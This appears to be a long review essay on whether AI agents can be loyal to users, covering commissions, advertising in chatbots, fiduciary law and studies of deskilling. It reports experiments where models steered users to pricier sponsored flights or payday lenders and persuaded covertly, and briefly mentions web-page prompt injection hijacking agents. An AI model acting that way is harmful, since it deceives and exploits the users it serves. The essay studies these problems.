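Almost every failure in the list depends on what counts as "disproportionately". Some conflict between people's interests is unavoidable, since providers have to earn money and an agent that books a restaurant's last table disappoints someone else. Gabriel and colleagues offer no formula for the right proportion. They argue that the influential 2021 proposal by Askell and others, that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, gives little guidance when helping one person harms another. They also doubt that adding up benefits and harms is always the right way to settle such conflicts, because people have rights. For example, whether an agent may reveal a flatmate's debts to get its user a discount does not depend on the size of the discount.

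Rights won't settle every case. For the rest, Gabriel and colleagues appeal to principles chosen through a fair public process, such as deliberation among a representative group of citizens. This follows Gabriel's earlier argument that people who disagree about morality should look for principles they can all accept as fair, without first agreeing on which are true.

Suppose such a process produced two sensible principles, that agents should do what their users ask and that they should not shift costs onto others. An agent then threatens every month to leave its user's network, because each threat wins the user a small discount. The calls take up staff time, and other customers probably pay for the discounts. Both principles apply, but neither determines when the threats should stop. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that this situation is normal. It cites findings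 that in a substantial share of the judgements used in training, the stated principles conflict or don't decide the matter, so somebody has to interpret them.

At present, developers often pay people to compare an assistant's answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) likens these workers to judges and objects that nobody scrutinises their discretion. Judges, by contrast, have to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. Gabriel and colleagues concede much of this, saying that developers often choose their principles privately and that the people who rate answers may be quite unlike the people who receive them.

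A defender of the four-way account can reply that it doesn't need a complete ranking. We can condemn the invented names or the story about the masts without calculating a proportion. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* also proposes that, at a minimum, an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. This is a good minimum, but it doesn't rule out monthly threats to leave, which are legal. Until a public process exists, the provider's staff will decide how many of these threats to allow.

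### Who decides what is good for the user

The charge of paternalism is that a company has no right to overrule adults' wishes in order to help them flourish. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours AI that supports flourishing, acknowledges that it is unclear when an assistant may resist someone's stated wishes, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define a good life.

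As with the free-range eggs, the charge of paternalism is more serious against an agent than against an advisor, because an agent can refuse to buy the unlimited data that its user asks for at midnight. Gabriel and colleagues can answer that their standard already forbids such a refusal, because the user neither asked for this protection nor expected it. The answer is sound, but it limits how much their account can do for the user's long-term good, because an assistant that follows their standard will never challenge someone who doesn't ask to be challenged.

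*Position* (2026), an article calling for language models that serve users' well-being, proposes limiting paternalism through choice, reversibility and transparency. Users would choose how much an assistant pushes back, see brief reasons tied to their own goals, and be able to override it. The article concedes that this doesn't remove all paternalism. The proposal also may achieve little, since a user who can turn off the objections with one tap will do so just when he had wanted to hear them. He could instead set a rule on a calm afternoon that the agent must wait until morning before buying extra data. The rule would put his earlier decision ahead of what he wants at midnight, but both preferences would be his own rather than the company's. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) treats how to weigh a person's present against his future as an unsolved dilemma.

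Defenders can also argue that following people's wishes is not neutral. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month with the warm versions made people want more AI companionship. An assistant that then provides more companionship satisfies a wish that its own design helped produce.

Developers can act on the evidence so far without a theory of the good life. They can stop training assistants to flatter people and seek their attachment, because the case against both rests on problems users can recognise themselves, such as an unresolved quarrel or a companion they enjoy less every week. A company needs a kind of permission that nobody has yet given it if it wants to steer people towards better lives.

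### Authors who work for a provider

*The Code That Binds Us* has six authors, five of whom listed a Google affiliation. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* has four, all of whom held posts at Google, one as a visiting professor. Google builds assistants, so it has an interest in how people judge them. That is a reason to check whether the papers' conclusions are lenient toward developers, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong, and people who work inside a company may understand its products better than its critics do.

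Two of the eight failures consist of developers gaining at other people's expense, and a developer's lost revenue doesn't count as a failure. The proposed remedies are milder than these criticisms. Manzini and colleagues compare developers to doctors and therapists, who have legal and professional duties to the people they care for, but don't go as far as saying that developers have the same duties. Most of their recommendations ask developers to do more research or design more carefully. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix flattery, and suggest that regulators could require audits before a model is released.

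Registering questions in advance partly protects experiments against this kind of interest, because a company that has published its question finds it harder to drop an unwelcome answer. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for a four-week trial with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the registered questions included whether a more engaging voice would change how lonely or emotionally dependent people became. Philosophers can't register an argument in advance, so readers have to look for the places where it is vague. One such place in the four-way account is the commission on the phone contract. The provider may not favour itself disproportionately, but nobody has said how many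 dollars a month would be disproportionate.

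## Whether an agent can be loyal to its user

A lawyer must put the client first and may not profit from the client's business without the client's consent, so clients don't have to work out how large a commission would be disproportionate. Several legal scholars and philosophers think AI agents should work under the same rule. On their view, there should be no commission on the phone contract unless the user knows about it and agrees to it.

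### What a representative owes a client

The law of agency, which is much older than AI, governs people who act for others. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this law to software, using the rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American case law. Under these rules, a representative is a fiduciary, someone who must use their power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit.

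Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, give two common justifications for such duties. One is that clients are vulnerable, as when patients trust doctors with their bodies. The other is that nobody can write a complete contract. A client who tried to list every way her lawyer could let her down would never finish the list, so the law fills the gaps with broad duties. Both justifications apply to someone who types "get me a better mobile phone contract" and leaves the rest to an agent. The main duties would work like this:

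- Loyalty: the agent may not choose a network because it pays the provider, or tell the network how much the user would be willing to pay.
- Care: it has to be competent and well informed, so it should notice the cancellation fee.
- Obedience: it follows lawful instructions and stays within its authority. If the instructions are vague, it works out what the user reasonably wants, and sometimes it has to ask. Operator failed in this duty when it bought the eggs.
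- Keeping the user informed: it reports facts the user would want to know, such as a price rise after six months.

Kolt sees a difficulty with the last duty. The legal test is what a representative knew or should have known, and researchers have no settled way to find out what an AI agent knows.

Software can't legally owe these duties, because the Restatement requires a representative to be a person, an organisation or a government body. If anyone owes them, it is probably the provider. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that many providers do, because they undertake to act for the user. A provider makes this undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, who reasonably relies on it. Small print that denies the undertaking does not cancel it. Power over somebody's interests would not be enough without an undertaking, since employers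 have such power over their employees without being their fiduciaries.

Lange developed this account for assistants that people use over a long period, and it fits one-off tasks less well. He expects a general assistant to qualify once someone has used it for months and told it a lot about themselves. An agent that someone downloads to change a phone contract and deletes the same evening may not qualify, even though it has signed a contract in that person's name. Kolt's approach handles this case better, because a human representative owes the client loyalty from the first task, as part of the job.

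### An illustration with a $40 commission

The following figures are invented. The phone-contract agent has found two contracts. Contract A saves the user $120 a year and pays the provider nothing. Contract B saves him $90 and pays the provider a $40 commission. To score each contract, the agent multiplies the commission by a weight and adds the user's saving. It picks the contract with the higher score.

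| Weight on the commission | Score of A | Score of B | The user saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 90 | $120 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 110 | $120 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 120 | $120 or $90 (a tie) |
| 1 | 120 | 130 | $90 |

B scores higher once the weight exceeds 0.75, because A is better for the user by 30, and 40 times 0.75 is 30. The user then gets a message that says "you save $90", which is true and will probably please him.

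A weight of 1 leaves this user $30 worse off than he could have been. It might look fair because it treats a dollar for the provider and a dollar for the user alike, and B does produce the larger total, $130 against $120, but a client doesn't hire a representative to maximise the total.

With a weight of 0.5, the agent picks A and the user loses nothing. Lange would still call this a breach of loyalty. He compares the agent to a trustee who puts trust money into a venture she personally profits from. She has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because her own interest affected her judgement. The same weight can harm the user if another network joins the bidding. At 0.5, a network whose contract is $30 worse for the user can still win by offering a commission of more than $60. At 0.1, it would need to offer more than $300. With any weight above zero, a seller can win the user's custom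 with a large enough commission, and the user never learns how large it must be.

Under fiduciary law, as Lange describes it, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it can't affect her judgement, and if that also fails she must stop the activity. The provider could eliminate this conflict by refusing commissions or passing them on to the user. If the user received the $40, B would be worth $130 to him and the agent could choose it without being disloyal. The provider could neutralise the conflict by keeping the commission figures away from the software that ranks contracts and the staff who adjust it. Lange doubts that neutralising works well for engagement, because companies train assistants on the same measures they profit from. Commissions look easier to separate, since an agent can compare phone contracts without information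 about who pays its provider.

Danaher's warning about companies with abhorrent motives doesn't help much here, because the provider's motives may be ordinary. Many decent businesses rely on commissions. Loyalty concerns how a company earns its money, which a user is more likely to discover than what its managers intend. But the user still can't see how much weight the agent gives to the company's income when it advises him.

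### Rewards, supervision and punishment

Clients have always relied on more than their representatives' consciences to ensure loyalty. Kolt examines the usual tools for this and finds that each works badly on software.

A client can reward a human agent for good work, as when a house seller pays an estate agent a percentage of the price. An AI agent doesn't want money. Engineers could perhaps build one that did, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

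A client can also supervise an agent. This is difficult even with human experts, because people hire them to do what they can't judge for themselves, and an AI agent may take too many steps too quickly for anyone to follow. Other AI systems could monitor it, though they may have the same faults. Punishment is difficult too, because fines, prison and disgrace don't deter an AI agent, and switching it off may harm people who depend on it.

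Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, see the same lack of self-interest as an advantage, because an assistant with no salary or pride to protect could be more loyal than any doctor or lawyer. They and Kolt can both be right about the software, but the $40 goes to the provider. The provider wants money and wants to avoid fines and bad publicity, so rewards and punishments may still work if regulators aim them at the provider.

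Software is also easier to test than a human representative. Researchers can give a model the same request hundreds of times and change only who is paying, which they can't do with an estate agent.

### Advertising in assistants

The question became practical in 2026, when OpenAI started to show adverts in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that adverts would not influence answers and would always be separate and clearly labelled. Only users of the free version and the cheapest subscription would see them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put revenue from adverts at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which now covered 89 countries. *Generative AI Advertising as a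 Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that the official documents of the main assistants mostly described clearly labelled adverts. Perplexity's help page said that advertisers could not pay to appear among the products Perplexity suggests.

A labelled advert below an answer is compatible with loyalty if the company keeps its promise not to let advertisers influence the answer. A newspaper can print an honest review of a car next to an advert for it. But readers can compare reviews, while a ChatGPT user sees one answer and can't tell whether it would have been different without the advertisers.

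In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as travel assistants for a company with sponsors. The company's standing instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not firmly order them to. Each model had two flights to offer, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much as the other. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Even when users asked to book the cheaper flight by name, every model sometimes brought up the sponsored one.

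The models recommended the expensive flight to apparently well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. Recommending it to rich travellers is disloyal even though a few hundred dollars matter less to them, just as a lawyer who overcharges only her wealthy clients is still cheating them.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models, ten of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). Their work also gives reason to be cautious about precise percentages. Their first attempt produced a sponsored rate of 4.7% instead of the expected 65% or so, because they had set too short a limit on replies from the software that graded the answers. After correcting this and similar problems, they reproduced the main findings.

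They also found an easy defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate at which the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the rate for the two OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. A user could make this request a standing instruction. But the company had given these models only a gentle hint, and they had been given both flights to compare. A provider determined to sell contract B could leave contract A out of the table.

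The table doesn't help when the product itself is bad for the user. In another test, Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user said they were in financial distress. The OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did in 958 of 1,000.

### Labels that people ignore

In 2020, Aguirre and colleagues rejected the idea that conflicts of interest could be remedied by telling users about them and letting users decide. They predicted that companies would bury the information in terms nobody reads, or repeat it so often that nobody noticed.

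Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) have since tested labels directly in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had steered them and, if so, towards which books. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

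| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing the sponsored books first made little difference, but a persuasive conversation nearly tripled their share compared with search. The warning and labels reduced that share by less than six percentage points, which was not statistically significant. These results are reassuring about labelled adverts beneath an independent answer, but worrying about adverts that converse with users. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can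 talk to after clicking on an advert. These users will know that they are dealing with a seller, but that may not protect them much, since the participants who saw the warning and labels also knew about the sponsorship.

It is harder to say whether Salvi and colleagues' participants were worse off. Nobody overpaid, and when the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about another 5% gave theirs up. These results show little harm, but Lange would still object because the participants thought they were getting advice.

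Kolt mentions a stricter alternative to disclosure, which is to presume that an agent is disloyal until it can explain how its actions served the user. For the phone contract, the provider would have to show why B was better for the user than A, and would therefore have to mention A, the one thing that "you save $90" leaves out.

### What sways a shopping agent

An agent can also fail its user when its provider has no stake in the outcome. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) analysed almost 4,000 simulated shopping decisions to see which features of a product listing influenced an agent. A "sponsored" tag reduced the odds of the agent choosing a product by a little over a fifth. In this respect the agent was more sceptical than Salvi and colleagues' human readers.

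The agent was much less sceptical of a badge that marked a product as the "overall pick". The study's estimates imply that the agent would be as likely to choose a product with the badge as an otherwise identical one without it, even if the badged product cost two to three times as much. Whoever awards the badge therefore has great influence over what the agent buys. When the researchers told the agent to ignore a product's position on the page and give priority to price, the badge was worth a price difference of only about 4%. Clear instructions help a good deal, but people use agents partly to avoid writing them.

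*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents receive offers from businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it without comparing it with any other. GPT-4.1 had the least biased result quoted, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. If real agents shopped like this, businesses would do better to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

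These are failures of care, not loyalty, like those of a lawyer who sincerely puts her client first but doesn't finish reading the contract. Hostile text on web pages is harder to classify. A page can include instructions, meant for the agent and not the user, to do something the user would never want. *Ads for Agents* (2026), which measures services that supply adverts to agents, cites research in which attackers reached agents through advertising. An agent that follows such instructions is working for the attacker, even though nobody bribed it and its provider may be honest. The relevant duty is again the provider's duty of care, because a user who isn't watching can't spot the text.

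### Shareholders and users

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection in 2019, when others were proposing to treat social media companies as "information fiduciaries". A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company makes its money by exploiting users' attention and data, it can't also be loyal to the users. A fiduciary with "sharply opposed loyalties teeters on the edge of contradiction", they write in a line quoted by Kolt. According to Lange, they also worried that such duties would be difficult to enforce for millions of users, and that the reassuring word "fiduciary" could take the place of stronger measures, such as breaking companies up.

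The legal contradiction seems manageable. Investment firms have shareholders and still owe duties to their clients, and directors can pursue profit within legal limits. Lange similarly says that loyalty permits a profitable business but not one that profits by sacrificing its users' interests. The commercial problem is more serious. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that a model can't be a user's trusted agent while its owner optimises it for the platform's profit. A provider that charges its users a fee can accept a duty of loyalty fairly easily. For one that depends on commissions, the duty could remove most of its income, which gives it a strong incentive to interpret the duty loosely.

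Lange therefore limits his proposal to assistants that people rely on over time, and offers it alongside regulation and competition policy. Khan and Pozen's worry about the word still applies, because a company that called its agent loyal would gain its users' trust long before anybody had checked how much weight the agent gave to the commission.

### The current law

Whether providers already owe their users loyalty is unsettled. American courts can find that a fiduciary relationship exists based on the facts of a case, for example when someone presents himself as an expert and wins a person's complete trust. Lange's argument about the undertaking is an attempt to fit assistants into that category.

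American law is clearer about deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive commercial practices, and Wu and colleagues explain that the Commission applies it to rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments to the company. A provider that called B "the best contract for you" because of the $40 would be taking a legal risk. Because the rule requires honesty but not loyalty, the provider could reduce that risk by disclosing the commission, even if it kept recommending B.

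Benthall and Shekman cite two American bills that drew on fiduciary principles, the Data Care Act of 2021 and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, but Congress passed neither. The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires data intermediaries, companies that help people control who uses their data, to act in those people's best interests. An intermediary may use the data only to provide that service, and can't make its price depend on whether customers use its other products. These rules don't cover shopping agents in general, but they show that lawmakers can turn loyalty into specific prohibitions. A similar rule for agents might bar providers from using a person's shopping history for anything except helping that person shop.

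### Agents on the user's side

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that people could have loyal agents without relying on the goodwill of large companies. Unlike a lawyer, who acts for one side in a deal, a platform such as Amazon stands between the two sides, sets the rules under which they meet and takes a cut. If the same companies also supply people's agents, Kapoor and colleagues expect the agents to work for the platforms and to know each user far more intimately than any website does now. Users would also find it hard to switch, since a new agent would have to learn everything about them again.

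One proposed alternative is the "agent advocate", which runs on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud and acts only for the user. It could read social media for the user and bring back friends' posts without the adverts or tracking. It could also combine feeds from several networks, or set up a group chat between people who use different messaging services. Proponents hope this would remove much of the platforms' power. People put up with platforms because leaving is tiresome and their friends are there, and an agent could do the tiresome work. Two people who each had a loyal agent could also deal with each other directly, without a company deciding what they see.

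Kapoor and colleagues want three things to make this possible: public access to capable models and computing power that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting such agents out. They admit that platform agents may be more convenient, that engineers don't yet know how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. They also admit that a company that starts out on the user's side may not stay there.

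The experiments on sponsored flights support part of their case. Maier and colleagues' open-weight models followed the company's hint almost as readily as OpenAI's did, so being downloadable doesn't make a model loyal. But the hint was in the standing instructions, which people who run their own agents write themselves. Most people will buy an agent instead and will need some assurance about the seller. Kapoor and colleagues suggest credentials that certify an agent's duty to its user, and independent clearing houses to protect transactions between agents against fraud and manipulation. Even an agent that its user fully controls could be misled by a badge or accept the first offer it gets.

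Kapoor and colleagues overstate the case when they call agent advocates a Pareto improvement on what will otherwise happen, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. Adverts pay for much of what people read online, and a publisher loses income when an agent retrieves an article without its adverts. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes two remedies. Publishers could share advertising revenue with the companies that run the agents, or the law could require agents to show the adverts, much as some broadcasters have to carry certain channels. Sharing the revenue would pay an agent's provider for what it puts in front of the user, which is the same problem as the $40 commission. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a better option, which is for agents to pay small sums for articles worth reading.

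### Loyalty that harms others

A perfectly loyal agent might harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised to have dinner with his wife on their twentieth anniversary and with a visiting secretary-general on the same evening. His assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

Aguirre and colleagues reply that real loyalty includes the user's values and manners. The man would presumably be horrified to learn about the plane, so an assistant that understood him would leave it alone. They would also give other people's interests a minimum weight and set some firm ethical limits. The reply works for decent users, but for others it depends entirely on the minimum weight and the limits. They accept that some people will misuse loyal assistants.

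Kolt goes further and rejects single-minded loyalty as the goal. He wants agents to promote a wider range of interests, and asks whether the companies that build them may expect some service in return. These two claims are separate. Human representatives have always had to respect limits that protect outsiders. A lawyer, for example, may not bribe a witness however much it would help her client, but this does not entitle her to take money from the other side. An agent can likewise give some weight to strangers on a delayed plane and none to its provider's commission. Supporters of loyalty therefore agree with the four-way account about society's claims but disagree with it about the developer's.

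Users can also have competing claims on the same provider. Suppose two people ask the same company's assistant for the last table at a restaurant. A lawyer would refuse to act for both sides in a dispute, but a provider with millions of customers can't realistically refuse to serve one of them. Benthall and Shekman describe a duty of impartiality that trustees already have when their beneficiaries' interests conflict. Trustees needn't treat everyone equally, but they may not let favouritism or their own interests influence how they weigh the beneficiaries' interests. Under that duty, the provider could give the table to whoever asked first, but not to whoever pays for the more expensive subscription.

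## Whether people lose the abilities they hand over

Carr expects people who rely on automation to lose their skills and, in time, much of their capacity for deep thought. Danaher expects smaller losses, limited to the tasks people hand over, and thinks many of them don't matter. The two are partly arguing about different things. Suppose a woman lets her phone translate for her whenever she is in France. Someone who warns that this is bad for her might mean any of four things:

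- She manages badly on the day the battery dies.
- She learns French more slowly than a classmate who does without the phone.
- She forgets French that she used to speak.
- She gets worse at thinking in general, even about matters that have nothing to do with French.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, if she never spoke French, she can't forget it, even if she is helpless without her phone. Since 2025, researchers have studied all four with larger samples and more realistic tasks than van Nimwegen's puzzle experiment. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

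### Managing without the tool

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, paid Americans to solve fraction problems online. In their first experiment, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for twelve problems. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then took it away without warning and gave everybody three more problems. People who had been given the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

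Part of that gap probably came from the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold with the AI's help, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, the researchers screened everyone before anyone could use the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension with 168 people, found a larger gap, with 76% correct against 89%.

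The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it this way, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so differences between the people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers may explain some of the gap, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

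The people with AI had missed some practice, though a quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds also makes unaided work feel slower and harder than before. They tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next morning. Participants were also paid the same whether or not their answers were right, so they had less reason to keep trying than someone choosing her own phone contract.

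People can also do worse without a tool simply because they no longer have its help. Shen and Tamkin mention a study in which AI worked like an "exoskeleton" for consultants with no technical training. The consultants could do data science while they had the AI but couldn't afterwards. This was not a decline, because they couldn't do it before they had the AI either.

Losing access to AI can even improve people's work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, describes a study of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around the time of Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. Beginners may have been spending time on suggestions they couldn't recognise as bad. Models write much better code now, so a ban today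 would probably be worse for beginners.

### Learning more slowly

Carr's argument is strongest when applied to learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored about four points lower and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

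The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. A typical programmer without the chatbot ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a typical programmer with it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no commercial reason to hope for this result.

The researchers also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the chatbot users by what they had done with it.

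| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote the code, and they then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| They asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| It wrote everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| They began with questions and later let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
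| They had it repeatedly check and repair their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the exact percentages mean little. But the two people with the highest scores let the chatbot write their code, as did the four who scored 39%, and the top two then spent a few more minutes finding out how it worked.

Studies of students show a similar pattern. In a field experiment in high-school mathematics that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better during practice but worse afterwards on their own. Liu and colleagues say a version of the tutor designed to support learning partly reduced this loss, while *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes the harm as largely avoided. Liu and colleagues also cite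 a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework retained less.

*PAUSE* (2026) analyzes 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they did worse on later supervised tests. Other changes in education could have contributed, since the study compares students before and after the release, but it covers a far longer period than any of the experiments.

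AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 participants. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to examine the bowel with doctors who had trained without it. Those trained with AI did better in their later independent examinations, though the study included only six doctors. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the trainee can then look at them herself. Landes and colleagues would call this inspiration, as in the example of Rahij pointing at the rain.

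Whether a learner benefits therefore depends a good deal on whether she still does the part of the work that teaches her something. That is hard to arrange. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### Losing a skill one already had

Experiments on learners provide little evidence about people with established skills, such as a father who compared phone contracts for twenty years and then stopped. The best evidence on such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer.

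*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The main comparison covered only examinations done without the software. In the three months before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

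A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, if AI caused it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was below the old unaided rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had merely come to rely on the software, one would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age and sex didn't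 capture.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among 13 doctors who together performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

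| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after using the software than before. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group. The result for experienced doctors is based on more than a thousand examinations in each phase.

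Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors on days without AI while they were still using it on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured them after it had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline could be temporary and end once the software is gone. Doctors who expect help the next day may look less carefully today, then look carefully again when they know that no help is coming. That would still be dangerous for patients examined in the meantime, but the doctors would have kept their skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills and found only the Polish study.

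Neither study lasted long enough to show whether the father will get worse at comparing phone contracts. The Polish doctors had used AI for about three months, and the Norwegian doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies. The father has stopped comparing contracts completely, and Danaher is probably right that he will get worse at it.

### Thinking less well in general

Claims that AI is making people stupid often draw on an essay-writing study that Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025. As *PAUSE* describes it, 54 people wrote essays while researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. Those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity across networks involved in memory and attention. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted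 Software Development* (2026), ChatGPT users also remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that session.

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation of these results. Weaker brain activity during a task may mean only that the software was doing some of the work. A cyclist's legs also do less on an electric bicycle, but that doesn't show that they have weakened. The poor recall is more informative, but it concerns one essay rather than the ability to write or think.

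Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt". Others have since used the phrase for quite different things, including students' declining skills and software teams that no longer understand their own programs. What it means to say that AI causes cognitive debt therefore depends on which of these the writer measured.

The other common evidence comes from surveys. In 2025, Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI more often had weaker critical thinking and did more cognitive offloading. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that office workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used AI. These are correlations, as Shen and Tamkin point out. AI may weaken people's thinking, or people who dislike thinking hard may use more AI. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, raises the possibility that they hand over work, get worse at it and then have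 to hand over more, but it does not show that this happens. It did find that older students and experienced AI users were not automatically more careful.

To show a general decline, researchers would have to have an AI take over one task and then find that people had become worse at a different one. None of the experiments described here did this. Liu and colleagues, for example, helped people with fractions and then tested them on fractions. Danaher asked critics to show that the damage spreads beyond the task, but they have not yet done so.

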